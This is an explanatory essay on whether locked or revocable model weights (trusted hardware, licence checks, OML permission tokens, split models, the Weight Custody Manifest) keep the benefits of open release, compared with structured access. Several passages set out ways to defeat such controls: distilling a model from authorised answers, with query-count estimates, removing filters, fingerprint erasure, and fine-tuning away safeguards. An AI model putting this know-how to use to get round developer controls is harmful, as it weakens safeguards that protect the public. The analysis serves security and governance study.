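# Do Locked or Revocable Model Weights Keep Any Benefits of Open Release?

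## What open release allows and what a lock changes

Locked model weights are AI model weights that a developer delivers in a form others can run on their own hardware but cannot read or freely change. They are also revocable if they stop working when the key holder, the party that decides whether the model may run, withdraws or does not renew permission. Both arrangements fall between two older ones, publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it on the developer's own computers to answer requests over the internet. Proponents often present locks as a way to get the advantages of both. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets out to reconcile open access with owner control. Whether a lock can do that depends on what people do with a published model.

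### Weights, open weights and open source

An AI model consists of code that specifies a long series of calculations, along with a very large set of numbers, called weights, used in those calculations. Developers train the model on many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. A large language model has billions of weights, and the largest have a trillion or more. Producing a leading model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

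Running a model means giving it an input, such as a question, and using the weights to calculate an output. Each run takes far less computation than training, though the biggest models still need data-centre machines. Most people who use AI never run a model themselves. They use a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper on what researchers need from models, defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may involve several models, with further steps before and after them, and the user cannot tell whether it does.

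In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The same paper adds that a release should include a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the full probability distribution. This distribution gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, while a chat window shows only the piece that the system selected.

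People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training code and data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of Meta's Llama models. Meta published the weights and the code for running them, but withheld the training code and attached a restrictive licence. BigScience released BLOOM's weights, data and code, but also limited how the model could be used. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires more than weights. Even fully open weights have gaps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone.

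Bengio and colleagues arrange the options for releasing a model in seven steps, from a model that outsiders cannot use, through hosted apps and APIs, to one with weights, data and code free of restrictions. None of the seven describes a model that sits on the user's machine but stays unreadable. Commercial demand for that arrangement is growing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that AI labs have customers who insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds within their own country's borders. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing its contract with the customer.

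### Five things a holder of open weights can do

Tse and colleagues list a dozen or so benefits of open release, from independent scrutiny to competition between firms. Nearly all of them depend on five things that a person with the weights file can do: run the model, inspect it, change it, keep it and pass it on.

The holder can run the model on its own hardware or on rented machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that this lets people use a model without sharing data with its developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. The model also works without a reliable internet connection.

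Inspection means white-box access, which lets researchers read the weights, observe the model's internal activity as it handles an input, and compute gradients. Gradients measure how the output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Black-box access only lets researchers send inputs and see outputs, which rules out some research on how models work internally.

Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it a little further for a new purpose. Developers have fine-tuned open models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Anyone with the weights can also store them at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, cut out parts of the model, or merge it with another. All of this takes much less money and skill than training a model from scratch, and so does removing the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight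 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Anyone who downloads open weights can keep them, whatever the developer later decides. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people now download more than three million times a month. This permanence can endanger the public, but it also guarantees that someone who has built a product or an experiment on a particular version will still have that version next year.

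Finally, the holder can pass the model on, with or without changes. A licence may forbid this, but nothing in the file prevents it. Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control of distribution.

Each of these abilities reduces the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user, or retire the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. A well-known list of five properties of open models by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), repeated in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), includes three gains for users (broader access, easier customisation, local use) and two losses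 for developers, who can neither rescind access nor monitor use. A lock therefore cannot restore a developer's power without reducing what the holder can do; for example, the holder cannot be sure of keeping a model that the developer can retire.

Four of the purposes that people cite for open release draw on the five abilities unequally:

- **Auditing** is an outsider's check on whether a model behaves as its developer claims. It requires running the model on inputs of the auditor's choice, and the deeper kinds require inspection. An auditor who wants to know what a malicious user could turn the model into must also change it.
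- **Research** needs nearly everything. Scientists inspect and change models, keep a fixed version so that they can repeat an experiment, and pass on their altered versions so that others can check the result.
- **Privacy** needs only the first ability, provided that running the model sends nothing revealing to anyone else.
- **Sovereignty**, the capacity of a state or an organisation to go on using AI whatever a foreign supplier decides, needs running and keeping above all. Changing matters too, for local languages and laws, and a government with many agencies will want to pass copies between them.

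### Four kinds of lock

The first lock keeps the weights encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The recipient may be able to do no more than put in questions and get answers on its own machine. In *Amulet* (2025), a design for phones and similar devices, the user receives only the final output, such as the label for a picture, without the scores behind it. Under the scheme in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), neither the encrypted weights nor the licence works if copied to a second device. The recipient may be able to do more if the key holder has approved software that allows it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of the security company OPAQUE warns developers that if the approved program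 includes a function for exporting the weights, the protected area will not stop it.

A periodic licence check lets the recipient use the model freely for a set time, the renewal period, after which the model needs fresh permission. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest combines this with the first lock, and a model that misses its renewal must stop answering and erase its key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar licence for AI chips that expires after a fixed amount of computation rather than on a set date. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. A recipient with a year between checks can work offline and has time to find a replacement if the key holder refuses to renew, but one with only an hour between checks has little more security than an API customer.

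Under the third lock, the recipient needs permission for each query. The model is on the recipient's machine but gives poor answers to any input that lacks a valid token from the owner. Cheng and colleagues' OML is the best-known proposal of this type. In its ideal form, the user sends the owner only a transformed version of the input, which may hide what the input was. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a simpler protocol in which the query itself goes to the platform. The recipient may well be able to read the model file, since Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every number in it. The attacker would find an altered model, with the permission check so entangled in the calculations that, if the design works, removing it would take as much work as training the model again.

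The last lock divides the model between the recipient and a server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines an arrangement in which the recipient holds the first few layers and the server holds the rest. The recipient's text stays on the recipient's machine, and the server receives the intermediate values those layers produce. The recipient can study its own layers but cannot get an answer without the server, so offline use is impossible. *SLIP* (2024) applies the same idea to protect the owner's intellectual property, and it also requires both sides to take part in every run.

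### The five abilities compared

In the table, "policy" means that the key holder (or, for an API, the developer) can decide either way. The column for periodic checks assumes the weights are also encrypted, as they are in the Weight Custody Manifest.

| The recipient can | Full open weights | Trusted execution environment | Periodic licence check | Permission for each query | Split model | Ordinary API |
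|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on its own hardware | Yes | Yes, on approved machines | Yes, until permission lapses | Yes, one approved query at a time | First layers only | No |
| Inspect it | Yes | Policy | Policy | Altered file in some designs; otherwise policy | Own layers; the rest is policy | Policy |
| Change it | Yes | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| Keep it indefinitely | Yes | Policy: yes if the key never expires | No | No | No | No |
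| Pass it on | Yes | Policy: the new machine needs approval | Policy: the new machine needs approval | Policy: the file can travel, but each query needs approval | No | No |

All of this assumes that the locks work. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on the chips behind trusted execution environments, and that a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. A determined recipient with a laboratory might turn some of the other cells into a "yes", but an ordinary hospital or university would not.

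So many cells depend on policy that knowing the type of lock tells a reader little about what the recipient can do with the model. One developer might use a trusted execution environment to deliver a model with approved fine-tuning tools, a view of its internal activity and a key that never expires. Another might use the same hardware but only let users query the model, and only until the end of the month. Developers can also grant some of these permissions through an API, as OpenAI has done by letting customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. The ability to inspect and change a model therefore counts in favour of a lock only where the key holder grants more than it would to an API customer, or cannot later withdraw what it grants.

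The top row is different because every lock except the split model lets the recipient run the whole calculation on a machine in its own building, which no ordinary API does. That could be very useful to a hospital with confidential records, but much less so to a scientist who wants to see how the model works. The arrangement is also close to what the governance researcher Toby Shevlane calls structured access, controlled use that prevents the user from modifying or reproducing the model. If the recipient cannot inspect the model, change it, count on keeping it or give it to anyone else, what does having it on the premises provide that an API does not?

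## The view that locked weights are structured access

On one view, a locked model on the recipient's premises is an API that runs on the recipient's hardware. The recipient may be able to keep all inputs on site, but someone else still decides what the model may be used for. Supporters of this view can apply the existing category of structured access to locked weights, because the researcher who defined it had already considered local copies.

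### The tool without the information

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes structured access as letting people use and study an AI system within a structure that prevents misuse and unwanted leaks of information. The post summarises Shevlane's 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. At the time, AI researchers who worried about dangerous work mostly discussed which code and weights to publish. Shevlane observed that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the information can copy it, but people can use the tool without having the information, just as they can use a search engine without receiving its code. Structured access provides only the tool, whereas publishing the weights provides both and keeping the model entirely private provides neither.

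Structured access requires the developer to control how people use the model and to stop them from escaping those controls by modifying or reproducing it. Shevlane's main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI's rules forbade certain applications, such as targeted political advertising, and the company could watch for violations and cut off the users responsible. OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers, so users could not evade the rules by retraining the model to ignore them or running a copy elsewhere. A developer that delivers a model to a customer's machine has to engineer the same protection.

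The ban on modification covers only changes the developer has not approved. Shevlane welcomed OpenAI's decision to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. He wanted developers to offer researchers much more, including versions of a model saved earlier in training and a way to run their own analysis code on a model without receiving its weights. A locked model that permits approved fine-tuning can therefore still count as structured access.

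### Shevlane on local copies

Shevlane's 2022 chapter also lists ways for developers to keep control of AI software that runs on users' own hardware: licence keys, time-limited licences, encrypted weights and trusted hardware. Today's locks use much the same methods. But Shevlane thought the cloud was better suited to structured access, mainly because developers cannot monitor what people do with a local copy. It is also harder to stop users from tampering with software on their own machines.

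Newer designs partly address these worries. Under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the developer approves a particular version of the software that runs the model. Each version is identified by its measurement, a cryptographic identifier for the software's exact state. Before the recipient's machine can decrypt the weights, it must answer a single-use challenge from a key service with an attestation, which is signed evidence from its hardware about the software it is running. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique describes running the public example with two versions of the software. The key service released the key to the approved version and refused it to a modified version whose measurement was not on the approved list.

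Developers often rely on filters outside the model to block harmful requests or answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has open weights can trivially disable them. With locked weights, if the filter is part of the approved software, a recipient who removes it changes the measurement and gets no key. Siddique's example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the logic of the check but not the hardware. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips.

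Monitoring is also possible. Secure hardware can keep a log while a machine is offline, as Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper that favours governing AI through hardware over restricting open models. The key holder could require the recipient to hand over that log before renewing permission. A hospital that bought a local model to keep its records to itself would probably object. Shevlane's worry about monitoring therefore still applies, but mostly because recipients would refuse to be monitored.

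### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case for the view can be set out as follows:

1. An arrangement is structured access if it lets people use a model, restricts how they use it, and prevents them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model.
2. Locked weights let the recipient use the model.
3. The key holder restricts that use through the software it approves or the permissions it grants.
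4. The lock prevents the recipient from making unapproved changes or working copies.
5. The definition does not depend on who owns the machine or where it stands.
6. Locked weights are therefore structured access.

People who hold this view often also claim that locked weights are not an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues make this claim in a footnote about split models, hardware locking (which ties a model to specific secure hardware) and homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it). They write that none of the three is an open-weight release in the traditional sense, because "users cannot independently run the full model". The paper's 22 authors include a researcher at Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, so the claim does not come only from people who want models closed.

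The footnote's reason fits some of the techniques better than others. With a split model, the user does not have all the layers. With homomorphic encryption, the developer would publish an encrypted model, but only the developer could encrypt inputs for it, so the user would need the developer's help with every question. Existing systems of this kind can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any leading language model. But a hardware-locked model may run in full on the user's own machine. The footnote's reason applies to it only if "independently" means without anyone else's permission, and a model that needs permission only once, on delivery, is arguably independent from then on.

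The people who build locks mostly agree that their products are not open-weight, which is telling because "open" is an attractive label for a product. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted file format for distributing what it calls closed-weight models. A user can copy the whole file but cannot load it properly without authorisation. The example Siddique ran is also labelled "closed-weight". Cheng and colleagues say in their slides that the O in OML stands for "open-access", not "open-weight", although they present OML as a third option beside APIs and open distribution.

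None of this proves that locked weights are structured access, since a model could be neither open-weight nor structured. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven steps, but a locked local copy fits neither list. It would fall between API access and downloadable weights. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is a new kind of release. It could also be another level of structured access, which already spans more than one of Solaiman's levels because both a hosted app and an API can provide it.

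### Location, change and the power to stop

Where a model runs matters a great deal to privacy, but it does not separate open release from structured access. Premise 5 is easy to doubt because people often explain open weights by location. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a table of release options, describes open-weight models as ones that users can download and run on their own computers. Taken literally, that would include an encrypted model that downloads and runs locally. But a start-up that runs a Llama model on a rented server can read, change and copy the weights, even though the machine is in someone else's data centre. The AMD and Intel servers on which OPAQUE tested its lock were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and moving them into a customer's basement would not have made the weights any more readable.

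Another candidate is the power to end a model's use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises Shevlane's idea as providing capabilities through controlled interfaces so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Shevlane does emphasise revocation. In the post, Shevlane cites the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are irreversible by the time they are apparent, and argues that a developer who can withdraw a model or narrow its scope can avoid this dilemma.

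Being able to stop a model does not by itself make access to it structured. Gomes discusses AI chips with expiring licences, which the chips can check offline. Suppose a university runs an ordinary open-weight model on such chips. The licensing authority can stop the university's machines, but the model remains open because the university can still read the weights, retrain the model, and move it to older chips that need no licence. Gomes treats this arrangement as a way to keep models open, which fits a little awkwardly with the paper's emphasis on running models "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider". The university would still depend on the licensing authority, even though that authority is not the model's developer.

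A better way to classify these cases is by who controls changes to the model. The start-up and the university can alter their models however they like, so they have open weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can make only the changes the developer's system accepts, so the customer has structured access.

By the same test, OML 1.0 is not structured access, though it is easily confused with a lock. In this interim scheme, the owner hands over readable weights containing hidden "fingerprints", which are secret questions to which the model gives distinctive answers. Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the scheme, embedded 24,576 fingerprints in a version of Llama with eight billion weights. If a company uses the model without reporting and paying for it, the owner can ask the secret questions and show whose model it is. This deters cheating, but it does not stop the company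 from changing the model, and according to the slides, the owner cannot take access back. The company possesses the weights under a contract, and the owner has a way to catch violations afterwards. The full version of OML, which requires permission for every input, is clearly structured access.

### A sealed appliance that never expires

The hardest case for the view is a lock that never needs renewal. A developer might sell a sealed machine containing an encrypted model, with the key held in protected hardware. (Google already offers its Gemini models on machines that can run disconnected from the internet, though not necessarily on these terms.) The buyer would never have to connect the machine to anything or ask permission again. The approved software would include a filter that refuses certain requests and that the buyer could not remove. The developer could not see what the buyer asks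 or turn the machine off.

If the hardware stays secure, the lock blocks modification as firmly as a cloud service would, but it is less certain to prevent reproduction. The buyer cannot copy the weights but can query the model as often as the machine can respond, and can train another model on the answers (distillation). Cheng and colleagues show theoretically that someone who controls a protected model and can make unlimited authorised queries can eventually reconstruct what it does. They conclude that owners have to limit the number of answers. A developer running an API can look for suspicious traffic and investigate the customer. A sealed machine could count its own queries and slow down, but it would have trouble distinguishing a hospital's heavy use from a competitor's distillation. Distillation is laborious, though, and would probably produce only an imperfect imitation of a large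 model.

The controls do restrict use, but they are fixed at release. If someone discovers a wording that gets past the filter, the developer will not see it happen and cannot send a correction. Some rules, such as OpenAI's ban on targeted political advertising, also depend on information that is not available on the machine. A filter can detect a request for a short message to retired voters, but it may lack the information to distinguish a campaign from a student writing an essay about one. A company that reviews accounts, approves applications and watches patterns of use is more likely to find out who is asking.

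The developer also loses its means of escaping the Collingridge dilemma, at least for machines it has already sold. If it stops selling them, the number in circulation stays fixed because buyers cannot make more copies. With open weights, the developer cannot stop people from using existing copies or making new ones.

The appliance still counts as "structured access" in Shevlane's original sense, because it restricts use and protects those restrictions from modification. It is a weak form, in which the developer makes all its decisions before delivery. It would not meet the stricter summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which requires monitoring and revocation. Under that paper's proposed rules, the most capable models would be available only with identity checks, logging and revocation. A local model with a renewable key and a log could perhaps meet those conditions,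 but the sealed appliance could not. The appliance would still ensure that the model in use is the one the developer tested, which the paper considers an advantage of controlled access. With open weights, by contrast, users can create altered versions that nobody has tested.

If the developer removes the filter, the appliance is just copy protection. The machine answers anything the buyer types, and the lock only prevents copying and alteration. Confining the model to one machine does restrict use, but only by limiting how many people can use it. Shevlane's use controls are meant to limit what people do with the model.

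Premise 3 is therefore the weak point of the argument, because some commercial locks exist mainly to protect the developer's property. Siddique told Pogorelec that the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer", whereas Shevlane wanted to protect other people from harmful uses of the model. The same mechanism can serve both purposes, but a developer that uses it only to prevent theft does little to restrict how the recipient uses the model. The conclusion holds only for locked weights whose approved software or permission system limits what the recipient may do.

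### What the classification leaves open

Locked weights can be a form of structured access and still offer the recipient more than an API does, though people who accept the classification sometimes assume otherwise. Cheng and colleagues begin their case for OML with three complaints about APIs: private data may leak, the provider has arbitrary power over accounts, and it may downgrade the model or manipulate its answers without telling anyone. A buyer of the sealed appliance would have much less to fear on all three counts, because the buyer's questions would stay in the building, nobody could close its account, and the model would not change after it arrived.

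Hosted models and locked local copies are both structured access, and the hosted model can sometimes be more useful. For example, a scientist who studies how models work might learn more from a hosted model with the research tools that Shevlane proposed than from a local copy that returns only text.

The classification also does not determine who holds the key. Shevlane suggested that developers could delegate decisions about permitted uses to a trusted, neutral third party. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, such a party could serve as the custodian, which signs the release policy with the developer and runs the service that hands out keys. If the custodian were independent of the developer and the policy limited its reasons for refusing a renewal, a recipient could have more secure access than most API customers do, though it still could not read or copy the weights.

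## The view that locked local copies keep part of openness

Builders who concede that a locked model is not an open-weight release still argue that it keeps some of the benefits of open weights, because the recipient's data can stay on site. Cheng and colleagues, from three universities and the Sentient Foundation, develop the theory behind this approach in their proposal for OML. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a more conventional design that developers can already try.

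### The builders' case

Cheng and colleagues blame the present choice between APIs and open weights on missing technology. An API lets the developer charge for a model and police its use, but the customer cannot check which model is answering or keep its data private. Open weights solve both problems for the customer, but give the developer no reliable way to earn money from the model or enforce safety rules. Cheng and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone can use a model but too few people pay for the next one.

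OML stands for the three properties that Cheng and colleagues want a model to have. People can obtain an "open-access" model and run it locally, but they cannot read how it works. Cheng and colleagues compare it to a compiled program, the form in which companies sell most desktop software, which few people would call open. A "monetizable" model earns money for its owner whenever someone uses it. A "loyal" model checks for the owner's permission before it gives a useful answer, so the owner does not have to rely on lawsuits to enforce the rules.

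A hospital could use a locked local copy of a model to analyse patient records that it is not allowed to send to an outside company, and pay for each diagnosis. A bank could use one to look for fraud without showing its transactions to a supplier. Cheng and colleagues also hope payments would reach everyone who contributed to a model, including people who improved it after its release.

How much openness a locked local copy preserves depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If the alternative was an API, the hospital gains the ability to run the model on its own premises, but if it was published weights, the hospital loses the ability to inspect, change and share them. The builders usually assume the alternative is an API. But if locked copies are profitable, developers who now publish their weights could also switch to them, and Cheng and colleagues do not estimate how many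 would.

### How OML works

In the ideal version of OML, the owner converts an ordinary model, M, into a protected one, M_oml, and distributes copies. Using a copy takes four steps:

1. The user takes an input x, such as a question, and computes h(x), a value that depends on the input. Cheng and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the input without showing it, much like a sealed envelope.
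2. The user sends h(x) to the owner. If the owner approves, it combines h(x) with a secret key to make a permission token, pₓ, and sends the token back.
3. The user runs the protected model locally on x and pₓ together.
4. A check inside the model tests whether the token matches the input. The model answers normally if it does and poorly if it does not.

Because each token depends on a particular input, a user cannot buy one token and use it for every question.

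Two conditions specify what "normally" and "poorly" mean. Both measure the distance between the protected model's answer and the original model's answer:

- **Fidelity:** with a valid token, distance(M_oml(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
- **Protection:** with an invalid token p, distance(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.

Suppose the original model estimates a 0.80 probability that a scan shows a tumour. If ε_utility is 0.01, the protected model must output a probability between 0.79 and 0.81 when the token is valid. If ε_robust is 0.3, it must output a probability below 0.50 when the token is invalid. A further condition limits how much the check can slow the model down.

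The protection condition cannot hold for every input. If a yes-or-no model were wrong every time the token was invalid, a user could reverse its answers. Answers given with an invalid token must therefore be uninformative. Some of them will be right by chance, so the condition makes sense only as an average over many inputs.

The design is secure if an attacker with full access to the file and a certain number of authorised queries can neither build a separate model that answers new inputs well nor forge a token for an input the owner has not approved.

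### Hiding the check

If a program verified the token and then ran the model, the user could immediately defeat the protection by finding the check and deleting it. OML therefore depends on entangling the check with the model.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a check can in principle be made hard to separate from the model using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Their proof assumes that some equivalent program exists in which the check and the model are inseparable. Scrambling would then make any other version just as hard to take apart. The technique is far too slow for real models, and they use it to show what is possible, not as a recommendation.

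The practical ways to lock a local copy trade speed against security differently. Ordinary software obfuscation barely slows the model, but a determined expert can undo it. Homomorphic encryption has the strongest mathematical guarantees, but it typically makes the calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so a one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. A trusted execution environment is much faster but requires trust in the chip maker. Cheng and colleagues thought it unsuitable for models with billions of weights until protected graphics processors were commercially available, but OPAQUE has since tested its own lock on such a processor. An owner can also combine methods by strongly protecting a small, essential part of the model and scrambling the rest.

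All of these locks make copying harder but not impossible. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues found that recent schemes for releasing protected weights offered only informal guarantees, and that a prominent one did not meet its own security goals.

### How many answers an owner can give

Cheng and colleagues showed that unlimited authorised queries and computing power defeat any version of OML. For example, a model that takes 12 yes-or-no facts about a patient has only 4,096 possible inputs. A user could pay for all 4,096 answers, store them in a table and never need the model again. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a table, so an attacker would have to distil it from a sample of its answers.

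Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many answers would be enough. An attacker who collects N authorised answers can make a good copy if

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

Here ε is the copy's average squared error, δ is the chance that the attempt fails, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The pseudo-dimension, d, measures how many different patterns the attacker's family of candidate models can fit. A more flexible family has a higher d and needs more examples.

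If C = 1, d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the natural logarithm of 1/δ is about 4.6, so N is 1,000,004.6 divided by 0.01, or about 100 million answers. A hospital with a thousand staff who each asked 100 questions a day would reach that number in less than three years. At one cent per answer, this would cost the hospital $1 million.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1.
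- The attacker's family of candidates includes an exact match for the protected model.
- The inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution that will be used to judge the copy.
- The attacker can find the candidate that best fits the answers, however much computation that takes.

A real hospital's questions would not be independent random draws, and finding the best fit for a large neural network is very difficult. A model with billions of weights would probably also have a much higher d. The copy in the example would be rather poor, since an average squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require 10 billion answers.

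However, the theorem gives a number of answers that is enough to make a copy, but it does not prove that a smaller number is safe. For models that only answer yes or no, Cheng and colleagues give a different formula, which gives only about 23 million answers for the same values of d, ε and δ (again with the constant set to 1). An attacker who can study the protected file may need even fewer. Customers could also pool their answers, so an owner enforcing a limit would have to count their answers together.

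The formula is therefore more useful for understanding what drives the risk than for setting a quota. It still matters for openness, because it implies that the owner of an OML model has a security reason to limit how many answers customers get, even if they are all honest and pay. A holder of open weights can run them as often as its machines allow.

### Independence and permission

Cheng and colleagues promise that OML models, once distributed, will be "independent of their creators", but every query needs the owner's permission. If the owner goes bankrupt or stops issuing tokens, all the copies stop giving useful answers, so the copies are not independent in the ordinary sense.

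The same problem affects the paper's comparison of ways to build OML. Cheng and colleagues define a "local" model as one that people can hold on their own premises and use without relying on a central entity. They count the versions based on obfuscation and encryption as local, but in the version based on homomorphic encryption, the user cannot read an answer until the owner decrypts it.

The promise is more plausible if "independent" means that the owner cannot alter copies it has already distributed. The file on the hospital's machine stays the same, so with a valid token the hospital will get the same quality of answers next year as it does today. OML therefore addresses the builders' complaint that API providers can quietly downgrade a model, but not their complaint about arbitrary power over accounts, since an owner can refuse tokens as easily as an API provider can close an account.

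Cheng and colleagues mention that owners could adopt a policy of issuing tokens in batches, which would help in some cases. A radiology department could request tokens for 10,000 stored scans on Monday and analyse them offline for the rest of the week. A doctor who wanted to discuss a case with the model could not request tokens in advance, because each token depends on the exact input and the doctor's next question depends on the model's last answer.

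### Approving a question without seeing it

OML is also supposed to protect the user's data while enforcing the owner's ethical rules. But it is unclear how the owner could tell whether a use is harmful if it receives only a commitment.

The owner can see who is asking and how often, which is enough to bill users or refuse a customer who has broken the rules before. But the owner cannot distinguish a question about making a vaccine from one about making a pathogen, because the user sends only a commitment that hides the question's content. If the user sends the question itself, the owner can judge it, but the user loses the privacy that was a main reason for running the model locally.

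One solution is to judge questions on the user's machine. Cheng and colleagues note that a program in a trusted execution environment can limit the number of queries and check inputs that contain sensitive data. Such a program could refuse forbidden questions without sending them to anyone. This is reasonable, but the local filter would then enforce the ethical rules, and the owner's token would add only billing and the power to cut someone off. In principle, the user could instead send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the hidden question passes an agreed test. This would require more computation, and the owner would still be relying on an automatic test.

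The commitment h(x) may not completely hide the question x. In Cheng and colleagues' formulation, h(x) depends only on x, so the same question always produces the same value. An owner who suspected that a hospital was asking about a particular patient could compute h for a few likely questions and look for a match. Adding a random number to each commitment would prevent this. Some versions of OML offer even less privacy. With homomorphic encryption, the user has to upload the readable input to the owner unless a trusted execution environment on the owner's side shields it.

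### What OML 1.0 keeps open

Cheng and colleagues expect the full version of OML to take years of research. OML 1.0, the fingerprinting scheme they consider ready for use, relies on penalties rather than a lock. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to send every query to a central platform. The platform records each query and returns a signed permission. Testers pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret fingerprint questions. If the service gives a fingerprint answer to a query the platform has no record of, the company can lose its deposit.

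The chance of detection rises quickly with the number of fingerprints. If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, its chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 1,024 fingerprints, a company that hid 1.4% of its queries would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every check. Each check reveals a fingerprint to the company, so testers can use each fingerprint only once.

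Because recipients can read and change all the weights, their fine-tuning might erase the fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training copies of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on 50,000 instruction examples. Of 1,024 fingerprints, 712 survived. With that many left, the company in the previous example would still have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection. Adding more fingerprints brought diminishing returns, since only 1,171 of 8,192 survived. The test covered ordinary fine-tuning, not deliberate attempts to remove the fingerprints.

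OML 1.0 therefore preserves more openness than the full design, but mainly because it gives up the lock. It also gives up some of what the builders promised. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not provide loyalty, since nothing stops the model from answering a harmful question. They also acknowledge that it is private only if use is free, because charging requires the company to send its queries to the platform.

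The penalties work best against companies that offer a model to the public, because a tester has to be able to query it. A hospital that ran OML 1.0 only for its own staff could ignore the reporting rule without any outside tester noticing. OML 1.0 is therefore least able to enforce payment when an organisation uses a model confidentially, which is its builders' main example of why local copies matter.

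### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, published in September 2026 as a developer preview, avoids some of OML's difficulties by checking the machine rather than each query. The manifest is a file that identifies the exact weights and lists the approved software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The developer and the custodian sign it, but the customer does not, so a customer that wants particular terms has to negotiate them beforehand.

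The customer's machine answers the key service's single-use challenge with an attestation that covers both the software's measurement and a temporary encryption key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too. The key service checks that the signatures and certificates are valid, that none have been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the model's key with the temporary key, so only the software that supplied the evidence can decrypt it. Someone who passed on another machine's valid evidence would receive a key they could not decrypt.

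The software can then decrypt the weights and answer questions until its next renewal is due. Siddique cautions that enforcing this deadline requires a suitable clock and a proper connection to that software. A program can also record that it has erased a key while the key is still in the machine's memory.

OPAQUE's public test suite has 91 cases covering signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and rules for fine-tuned versions. All 91 passed when Siddique ran them. The tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, and Siddique describes them as a self-test rather than independent certification. OPAQUE has also run the system on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and it told Pogorelec that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The public tests are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly,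 and the hardware runs suggest that the exchange works on real chips. Neither shows how reliable the system would be over months of ordinary use.

This gives the customer more independence than the ideal version of OML. The developer does not have to approve individual questions, so it does not need to receive them in any form. The model can also work without the developer between renewals, and the length of that interval matters a great deal to anyone who needs to work offline. The customer can see from the manifest exactly which model and software the parties approved, which an API customer usually has to take on trust.

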